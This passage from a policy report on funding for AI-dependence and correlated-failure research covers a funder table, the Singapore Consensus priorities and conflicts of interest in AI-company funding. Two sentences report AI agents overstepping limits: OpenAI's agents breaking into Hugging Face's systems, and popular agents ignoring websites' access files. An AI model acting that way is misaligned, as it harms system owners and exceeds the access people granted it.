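The table below separates promised funding from awarded funding. It does not cover Schmidt Sciences' own programmes, the Cooperative AI Foundation, or public research funders in the EU, Canada and the United States, any of which may support relevant work.

| Funder | Date | Sum | Status | Stated aim | Fit with dependence, correlated failure or overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
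| UK government, Systemic AI Safety Grants | 2024–25 | Up to £4 million | Awarded to 20 projects | Protecting society as it adopts AI | Named in the call, but central to few projects |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | June 2026 | Over $130 million | Being finalised in June, no list found | Biosecurity, cyber defence, model safety, young people | Partial, through research on learning |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Over €170 million | Promised | Effects of AI on jobs | Indirect |
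| AI Safety Fund, second group | After June 2025 | Over $5 million | Awarded to 11 projects | Safety and security of advanced models | Two projects on interacting agents |
| Founders Pledge | Early 2026 | Over $1 million | Awarded in five grants | Testing models and coordinating governance | Indirect |
| OpenAI, policy grants | August 2026 | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | Awarded to 14 projects | Economic opportunity and resilience | None |
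| OpenAI, Daybreak | September 2026 | $1 billion, partly in subsidised products | Promised | Cyber defence of essential services | Protects services, but may add a shared dependence |
| Rockefeller and OpenAI Foundations | 2026 | $50 million | Open call | Use of AI in city services | Pays for adoption |
| Humanity AI | September 2026 | $10 million | Open call | Community influence over AI | Favours open models |
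| OpenAI, Anthropic and Simons Foundation | October 2026 | $15 million in money and resources | Promised | Evaluation of AI-produced mathematics | Checking AI's work in one field |

Of the ten programmes, only the UK one explicitly called for research on overreliance and on AI systems failing together, and most of its money went to other subjects. The private programmes together leave the same gap in funding, though they can't be blamed for it because they never set out to fill it.

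### What scientists want funded

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies and government institutes, helped write it. The 2026 edition is the first to make societal resilience a main heading, because the past year's accidents and misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

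Its lists of research on monitoring AI and responding to incidents don't name overreliance or dependence on a few suppliers. Several of the items would help with both, though:

- **Tracking use.** Researchers want better data on where people use AI and what unexpected effects it has, without exposing private conversations. Such data could form the basis for a map of dependence.
- **Tracing a model's origins.** Some methods look for hidden marks in a model's weights or its text, and others infer which earlier model it came from. A bank could use them to check whether its backup model was built from its main one. They might also explain why Palmyra X v3 and Google's text-unicorn gave almost identical wrong answers. Researchers still need to find out how well the marks survive further training.
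- **Reporting incidents.** Casper and Mindermann compare this to the way rival aircraft manufacturers pool their accident data.
- **Managing agents.** Systems for identifying AI agents and settling how they deal with each other could help investigators trace a failure of interaction. Some popular agents already ignore the files in which websites tell automated visitors what they may access.
- **Recovering from disruption.** The list calls for research on how institutions can recover, but gives it a single line.

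Recovery is the item closest to the problem of an AI outage, and none of the awards described above is mainly about it. This may be partly because the Singapore list covers only technical research, not policy. Detecting copied models is a technical problem, but deciding how many spare radiologists a country should pay for is mostly a question of policy and economics. A funder who followed the list closely could therefore support excellent research and still miss much of what a hospital needs to know.

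Casper and Mindermann also point out that societies get better at handling disruptions with practice but have few chances to practise. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 was one chance, but nobody appears to have measured its effects. A funder with even £100,000 set aside for emergencies could have paid a team to interview affected companies that week, before they forgot what had gone wrong. Ordinary calls for proposals, such as the one for the UK's Challenge Fund, are much too slow for this.

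### Should researchers take AI companies' money?

AI companies supply or back much of the private money in the table, and research on dependence could reduce their sales. A good study might find that hospitals should keep more staff, pay for a rival's model as a backup, or not use AI for some tasks at all. O'Reilly, Strauss and colleagues argue in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* that conflicts between how a company makes money and society's interests cause a class of generally foreseeable AI risks. Their argument concerns products, but companies have the same incentives when choosing which research to support.

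A company can distort the evidence by choosing which studies to fund, without asking anyone to change a result. Suppose twenty honest teams want to find out whether AI weakens professional skills. Ten plan to test people the same afternoon they use it, when few losses would have had time to appear, and ten plan to follow them for two years. If a company funds only the first ten, most of the published studies will find little or no harm, and readers will get the wrong impression even if every paper is accurate and carefully reviewed.

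Researchers who hope for another grant may also avoid awkward questions. Grants paid in credits for one company's models make it cheaper to study that company alone, but a team that wants to know whether models from five companies make the same mistakes needs access to all five.

There is a good case for taking AI companies' money anyway. The companies know which customers use which models, how often the models fail and what happens when they change, and outsiders can learn much of this only with their help. Company-funded research can also produce findings that are unfavourable to the company. Shen and Tamkin's study at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, found that programmers who used an AI assistant learned less. One published study doesn't show how many others a company decided not to run, but it is a reason not to dismiss all such research. Refusing the money could also mean that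 nobody does the work, since the UK government still hasn't opened the second phase of its own programme.

How a grant program is run matters more than where its money comes from. A company's influence is limited only if someone else chooses both the research questions and the grantees, and if researchers' contracts let them publish without the company's approval. An independent selection panel isn't enough if the company has already written a call for proposals that leaves out dependence on AI. OpenAI's policy grants had a similar limit, because they funded work on ideas from the company's own policy paper, although it encouraged applicants to challenge its assumptions.

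Some existing arrangements put more distance between companies and researchers. OpenAI's £5.6 million goes to the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute runs, and the Simons Foundation is a partner in the mathematics programme. The AI Safety Fund has moved closer to the companies. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed it until announcing its own closure in June 2025. The Frontier Model Forum then took over, so an industry body now runs a fund meant to support independent evaluation of its members' models. The Forum describes the selection of projects as rigorous, and nothing suggests that its members interfered.

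Charities can depend on AI companies even when no company has a say in their grants. Coefficient Giving, a large American grant-maker, supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. Redwood was one of two organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. An investigator with its own funding is freer to displease the company it investigates. But Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that independent scrutiny increasingly depends on AI companies' valuations. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public as planned.

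The OpenAI Foundation is in a more extreme version of the same position. At the end of 2025, its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion, compared with the $14 million it had on hand a year earlier. If OpenAI's value halved, the Foundation would lose more than $80 billion.

This is the same kind of shared exposure that made the twenty banks with home loans fragile. A serious AI failure could lower the value of several AI companies at once, and so reduce the money available to investigate it. Funders can protect research against this by holding other investments and by paying for long projects in advance. A five-year study of hospital staff that already has all its money in the bank can continue after a crash in AI shares, when its findings might be needed most.
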